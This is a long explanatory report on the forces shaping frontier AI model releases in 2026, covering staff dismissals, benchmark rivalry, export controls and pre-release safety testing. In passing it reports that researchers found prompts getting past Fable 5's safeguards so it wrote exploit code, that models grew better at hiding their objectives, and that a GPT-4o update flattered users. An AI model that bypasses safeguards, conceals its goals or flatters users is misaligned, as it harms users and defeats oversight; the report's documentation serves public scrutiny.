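Two days before Robinson's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust its work requires.

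The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

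Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule on confidential information to make a system safer. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he also said that the kind of information matters a great deal in judging such a drastic step (quoted in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026)). OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

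The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, the messages could affect releases more than the loss of three people would. Outside testers rely on staff to tell them where to look, and an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may say nothing.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on them to do so on 8 October. He argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit for building safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million.

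Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, described the opposite view among colleagues. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Coxon saw this as fatalism, in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe.

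When someone who trains models resigns, the lab loses skill it needs for the next model, whereas a safety researcher's resignation may remove an objector and let the lab launch just as fast. Suppose a lab has 20 safety researchers, each with an independent 5% chance of persuading it to delay a dangerous launch. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If one leaves, that falls only to 62%, but if ten leave, it falls to 40%. Replacing those ten with people half as persuasive would raise it to 54%.

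On these numbers, a single public resignation only slightly reduces objectors' influence inside the lab and may reach millions of people. Ten resignations reduce that influence much more, and the tenth letter will probably get less attention than the first. Bengio's appeal therefore makes most sense for researchers whom the lab needs to train its models, or for safety staff whose objections it already ignores. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely, so both labs have many potential objectors.

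Where departing staff go also affects how much influence they have over releases. Benton was about to join METR, which can examine several labs but sees only what they let it see. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021, then spent years outside the company. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of its foundation, with a seat on the committee that can halt a release, which gives him more formal power over a launch than most people who stayed.

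Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. But the founders also added a competitor to the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows now consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

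### What evidence would settle it

If a lab's testing gets worse after a resignation, it might have done so anyway, because people tend to leave when they think the lab is becoming careless. Improvements may also have other causes. OpenAI introduced stricter procedures six weeks after Robinson's essay, but it had been rewriting its rules since August. The autumn's protests did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from launching new flagship models in November, though nobody outside the companies knows whether either added tests.

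The evidence that departing employees can change a company's behaviour is better when one raises a specific complaint and the company soon responds. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, had refused to sign. Within days, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. Public pressure clearly worked in this case, but OpenAI gave up little by dropping the terms, and doing so didn't delay any model.

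To measure what the lab loses when objectors leave, an outside evaluator would need records of who objected before each launch, what the lab changed in response, and who replaced those who left. If objections became rarer while tests kept finding as many problems, the departures would probably have removed a useful check. The effect on hiring would show up in candidates' reasons for refusing offers. Amodei's recruits have been giving rival companies such reasons for years.

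## How do reputation and public opinion affect releases?

Job candidates and most customers, investors and officials cannot inspect a lab's unreleased models, so they judge the lab largely by what it has launched. A launch can therefore improve a lab's reputation even if few people buy the new model.

### What a launch tells outsiders

A lab can claim anything about a model that only its own staff can use. After a launch, outsiders can test the claim.

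| Audience | What a launch shows | Could a result from an unreleased model show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether the model does their work at a price they will pay | No, because they cannot try it on their own tasks |
| Recruits | That the lab has good methods and enough chips | Mostly, since researchers can judge a scientific result |
| Investors | That the lab has something new to sell | Partly, because it shows ability but not sales |
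| Officials | Which abilities the public, including attackers, now has | No, but it warns them what may come next |

Labs adjust their message to the audience. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said artificial general intelligence had arrived. That remark might matter a good deal to investors and to researchers choosing an employer, but it tells a company choosing customer support software little. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* addressed customers more directly, promising better professional work for less money.

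Silence affects a lab's reputation too. If, for example, outsiders know that several labs have new models, and think each model is equally likely to be weak, average or strong, scoring 160, 170 or 180 on some index, they will guess 170 for any lab that says nothing. Labs with strong models gain by proving it, and once they have, outsiders lower their guess for the others to 165. Labs with average models now look worse than they are, so they prove their scores too. Outsiders then conclude that any lab still silent has a weak model. Economists call this unravelling.

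Outsiders may tolerate a lab's silence while it tests a model if its last model led the field or if they already think the lab is careful. They don't give the same leeway to a lab they believe is behind, so that lab has the most to gain from a launch. But a hurried launch can confirm their low opinion, as happened to Google when its publicity for Bard included a wrong answer.

### How benchmark rankings keep score

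Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so anyone can quickly rank the labs. GPT-6 Astra initially led with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had tied Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

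Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 when it was released on 9 November. Astra had a score of 169 by then, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead represents about four months of progress. OpenAI roughly tied the record eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models at the top of the index in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

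If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.2 for ten more days, customers would have received much the same model, but Anthropic might never have held the record alone. Because of rankings, a short delay can hurt a lab's reputation even when it has little effect on sales.

The top ranking is a poor guide to which model a customer should buy. Astra's early lead came from mathematics, where it scored 170, while Fable 5.1 beat it 167 to 164 on software engineering. When Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than the older Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

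Labs also choose which comparisons to advertise. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost came from one test, Agents' Last Exam, but it made the headline of International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise that test for choosing fields by their size in the economy instead of by how much frontier AI will affect them. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but it did badly at software engineering.

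Some benchmarks are also faulty. Epoch AI reached verdicts on four in October and judged three flawed. An index that combines many tests makes it harder for a lab to advertise only its best result, but a lab can still time a launch to take the lead on it.

### Gaining a reputation without a release

A lab can show its ability in mathematics without releasing its model, because other people can check a proof without using the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress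 on roughly 9% of them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed this statement about how prime numbers are distributed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof.

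Such results can bring a lab some of the same benefits as a launch. They show researchers that the lab has strong models and interesting problems, and they show investors progress before there is anything to buy. Anthropic did not announce the Riemann proof before it set its offer price on 18 November, which suggests that it was not using the proof to raise that price, although rules on publicity before a share sale may have discouraged an earlier announcement.

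Publicizing an unreleased model's results may also make customers impatient. OpenAI spent weeks previewing Astra's mathematical results before its launch, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a review of the model. The launch post said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing problems. The previews built up interest in a model that nobody outside OpenAI could buy yet. Customers who know that a better model exists may ask for early access or postpone a contract for the current one, and both give the lab a reason to release the new model.

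The strength of that demand depends on the audience. Few businesses need a new theorem, and they can learn little from the 9% success rate about whether a model will process invoices reliably. But the same skill might matter a great deal to a chip designer or a bank's quantitative traders. Publishing results therefore probably reduces pressure from recruits, and temporarily from investors, but increases it from customers with hard technical work. If Alpöge used a version of Claude already on sale, his proof advertised an existing product and created no new demand for a release.

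Labs can also hurry a scientific result. Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as 60,000 pages. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, said Anthropic's announcement had forced him to publish his own attempt early. Hurrying a model release is riskier because it can put a dangerous model in public hands, while a hurried proof mostly takes up other mathematicians' time.

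### Do warnings work as advertising?

When a lab says its model is too dangerous to release, it also tells the public that the model is powerful. In cybersecurity, the skills that make a model dangerous are almost the same ones that attract customers. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) describes how, two days before Astra went on sale, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to chosen partners. The warning became part of the launch publicity, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

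Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking headlines when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. OpenAI announced the language model, which wrote unusually fluent text, in February but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

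OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so its warning about GPT-2 could not have increased sales. The warning may have helped it attract staff and money. The company created a for-profit arm in March, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. But a cautious lab would also release a model in stages and watch for misuse at each one. The precaution could have been sensible even though GPT-2 looks harmless now and the warning seems exaggerated.

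Jack Clark, whose policy team at OpenAI made the case for withholding GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic. On 4 June 2026, he and Marina Favaro published a report arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic had announced its draft listing documents three days earlier. Fable 5 went on sale five days after the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within about two weeks, both companies published warnings, launched their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed to list their shares.

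The timing looks bad but doesn't reveal the motive, as techtrenches.dev concedes. A chief executive facing a prisoner's dilemma like the two-lab game could sincerely call for a slowdown and still launch a model the next day.

The warning may also be accurate. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could attack major browsers. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by November GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's offline tests, without human help and for about $1,000 each. This was easier than finding unknown flaws, because GLM 5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Still, it suggests that Anthropic had not invented the danger. An accurate warning can also be good publicity, so accuracy alone does not show why a lab gave it.

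### What would show that a lab means it?

The most useful evidence that a lab means its warnings is conduct that a lab interested only in publicity would avoid. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to mean its warnings or to use them as advertising. If 80% of both kinds of lab would warn and launch in the same month, seeing a lab do so doesn't change the odds. But if 30% of sincere labs and only 5% of the others would withhold a finished model that they were free to sell, seeing a lab withhold one raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to about 86%.

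By that standard, Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence of sincerity than anything it published in June. The company held the model back when its own rules did not require it to, and offered partners free usage. The evidence would be stronger if the restriction had lasted longer than two months, because a short restriction can also build interest in a successor.

Anthropic's call for a slowdown is weaker evidence, because the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A conditional promise can help labs stop together, but a lab gives up little by making one while the condition seems unlikely to be met. The website techtrenches.dev goes too far in calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" on the grounds that at least one competitor will refuse. A lab could make its position more convincing by supporting a law that restricts its own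 next model. If it instead supported rules that mainly burden smaller companies, that would fit the suspicion that it wants protection from competition.

The dangers a lab chooses to publicise can also help outsiders judge whether its warnings are marketing. Calling a model extraordinarily capable is better advertising than calling it unreliable. Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at hiding their objectives gives customers little reason to buy, but the company made it in a prospectus, where omitting a known risk could have led to lawsuits. A lab can also say in advance what evidence would lead it to lift a restriction. If it lifts the restriction when a rival launches, before that evidence arrives, outsiders have reason to doubt the original warning.

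### Has public opinion changed a release?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The sampling error of 2.9 percentage points is too small to put the overall majority in doubt. However, the interviews took place soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so some of the concern may reflect that month's news.

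There is no sign that this majority has delayed a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new flagships within six weeks of the poll's publication. Respondents were judging the speed of development, and a lab can keep developing quickly while releasing less. Many people who dislike the pace still use the products, and businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue, buy for other reasons.

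Companies have changed models after release when users complained about something specific. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users circulated historically inaccurate images. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. That August OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users who missed it. The last case shows that public pressure does not always make companies more cautious, since these users wanted more access.

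Voters who want a slower pace have no comparable product to complain about, so they have to rely mostly on elections and officials. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Voters did not clearly favour either party on AI, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

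## What do governments ask of labs that release models?

Unlike customers, staff and voters, a government can order a lab to take a model off the market. The US government in effect did so in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that expressly avoided compulsory licensing. His administration wanted American labs to stay ahead of China and American defenders to have the labs' best models, but it also feared what foreign armies might do with the same models.

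### Staying ahead of China

Trump has usually argued for speed. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order because he didn't want anything to get in the way of the country's lead over China, PBS reported. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary government review period from 90 days to 30.

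Chinese open-weight models are central to his side of the argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would let China, whose open models are catching up, take the lead. A foreign company that loses access to Claude can download a model such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and keep running it whatever either government later decides. If an American lab withholds a model for long, Chinese developers have a better chance of winning customers abroad.

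But an early release can help China catch up, because Chinese labs can train their own models on a released model's answers. Competition with China is therefore a stronger reason to develop models quickly than to sell them quickly.

The government also wants to buy models. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, roughly what the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. A sum that small gives a lab little reason to change a launch. Trump's June order could create wider demand, since it directs officials to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

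### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already had access to Claude when its dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

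In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, which would mean that some uses may be legal only because legislators did not foresee them. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

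Trump then announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work and said the agreement contained similar limits. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

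Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. According to Nolan, the court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech.

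On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The ruling supports a ban on using Claude in the military and in contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors can still use it in work for other customers. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

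The dispute was about terms of use, and Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to launch anything sooner. It still matters for releases because the government punished a lab for the conditions the lab set on access. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, reportedly had access to Mythos Preview despite the designation.

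### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude, had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A US official told Axios that the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

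Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Amodei on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable models to any other country or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could still sell to Americans, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

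Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The legal argument was new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies three departures from earlier practice:

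- **The controlled item.** The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only its weights.
- **Remote access.** It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
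- **Geographical reach.** It relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries but applied the rule to foreigners everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

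Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could download from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check the claim. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone would extend a small bypass until it reached the far stronger abilities behind the filters.

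Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for tests.

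In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe launches, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process. It also argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all frontier launches, since no lab can yet make a model that resists every bypass attempt.

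### Government testing before release

Under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models before launch. More companies made such agreements in 2026, and officials were not blocking releases at that point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, runs many of the tests.

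Trump's order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure in three steps:

1. A lab can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of cyber ability.
2. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
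3. The lab and the government choose together which partners get early access.

All three steps are voluntary. They deal only with cyber abilities, so a model that deceived its users or helped with biological weapons would not qualify on those grounds.

OpenAI went through something similar while officials were still writing the rules. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this the long-term norm but called it the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after further government tests. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the release and told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted".

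That was correct under the June order. But Anthropic had declined to pause a launch two weeks before OpenAI's preview, and had lost the use of its two best models. Any lab that saw this had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing in phases, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. It might therefore have limited access for a time even without a request.

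The White House decided to share the details of the testing framework only with participating companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a lab could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because outsiders who don't know the rules can't tell whether a government test has delayed a lab's launch, or check whether officials treat every lab alike.

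A full 30-day review can delay a release by less than 30 days if the lab hands over the model while still running its own tests. A lab loses most when it is the only one waiting, as Anthropic was in June.

On 29 September Trump hosted leaders of the main AI companies for lunch at the White House, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei and Musk had called for a slower pace that month, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Trump and the executives signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The same day he promised never to stifle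 AI's growth, so he was presenting the reviews as compatible with rapid development.

### What the law requires at release

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require it by law. California, New York and the European Union have gone furthest in setting rules for frontier models.

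| Law | When it applies | What a large lab must do before or at release | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No, but fines can reach $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
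| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The report that accompanies a new model must summarise the lab's assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The lab must also follow its own published framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, doing so is illegal.

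The fine is too small to deter a large lab by itself. In the earlier example, a new model brought in an extra $500 million a month, so a $1 million fine would equal about an hour and a half of that profit. A lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to break a safety promise quietly, but it may also encourage labs to promise less.

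A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Labs will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws face opposition from Trump, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

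The EU law has more force. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. A lab doesn't need permission to launch, but if the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require the lab to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

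European privacy regulators have already interrupted releases under older law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. That June, Google postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, and both companies kept offering their chatbots elsewhere.

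The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further than any of these laws. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Unlike the rules on releases, it would also cover models that a lab trains but does not release. The bill has not become law, and Trump could veto it.

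### Would a pause in one country hand the lead to another?

The answer depends on the size of the lead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More recently, the reports that Mythos Preview and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox also came about seven months apart, although the two tests were different.

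Both comparisons use models that outsiders can examine. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use much stronger models internally, so the American lead in development is probably longer than the lead in released models, unless Chinese labs are holding back just as much.

If American labs stopped all training for two months and Chinese labs carried on at their usual speed, a seven-month lead would fall to five months. A seven-month pause would erase the lead, so the warning about China is sound for a long pause that China does not join. But Chinese labs learn from American models and publications. If they moved at half speed when they had nothing new to copy, a two-month American pause would shorten the lead by only one month.

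If AI began to automate AI research, even a short lead could matter a great deal, because the country that automated it first might keep extending its lead. That is the best reason to worry about losing a month or two, but it is also a reason for more testing, since the models involved would be the most dangerous ones.

China regulates releases too. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities, and many must first pass a security assessment, though the assessment deals largely with political content. If the United States required testing before release, American labs would be competing with Chinese labs that also face rules.

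More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped with its wording. Such a framework would remove most of the objection about China. But ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported that Trump said before the September meeting that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

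Delaying releases sets a country back much less than pausing training does, and the same is true of a single lab. If every American launch waited 30 days for government tests, the American lead in released models would shrink only once, from about seven months to six, because the delays would not add up across launches. The American lead in development need not shrink at all.

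## Does the pressure to release weaken safety testing?

Safety tests before a launch protect people only if they can reveal a danger and the lab acts on what they reveal. Pressure to release could lead a lab to give testers less time, let them examine less, publish its findings late or not at all, or launch despite a bad result. These failures don't always occur together. A lab can run weak tests for months, or run good ones in a week and then ignore the results.

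### Testing time

The best-known evidence is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, some staff and some outsiders, said the company had recently given testers just days to assess new models. Some had less than a week for o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, and one person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

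Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The company also cited its automated tools and its tests of nearly final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Labs' system cards and testers' reports let us partly check whether this happens. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some entries by hand. The table adds a figure for Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) published in September.

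| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months earlier |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About two and a half months, over several versions |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
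| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
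| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Outside testers had longer with GPT-4 and GPT-4o than with most later models, but they saw successive versions while OpenAI was still developing each model. Most of the figures for later models cover one organisation's work on one or two late versions.

The time outside testers get with models has not declined steadily since late 2024. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks and then fell to two. Its time with Anthropic's models rose from about a week to ten business days. UK AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with the two earlier Claude models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. METR also had at least two weeks with o3, while other testers reportedly had less than one. The Financial Times' sources may therefore have accurately described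 their own experience but not that of all testers.

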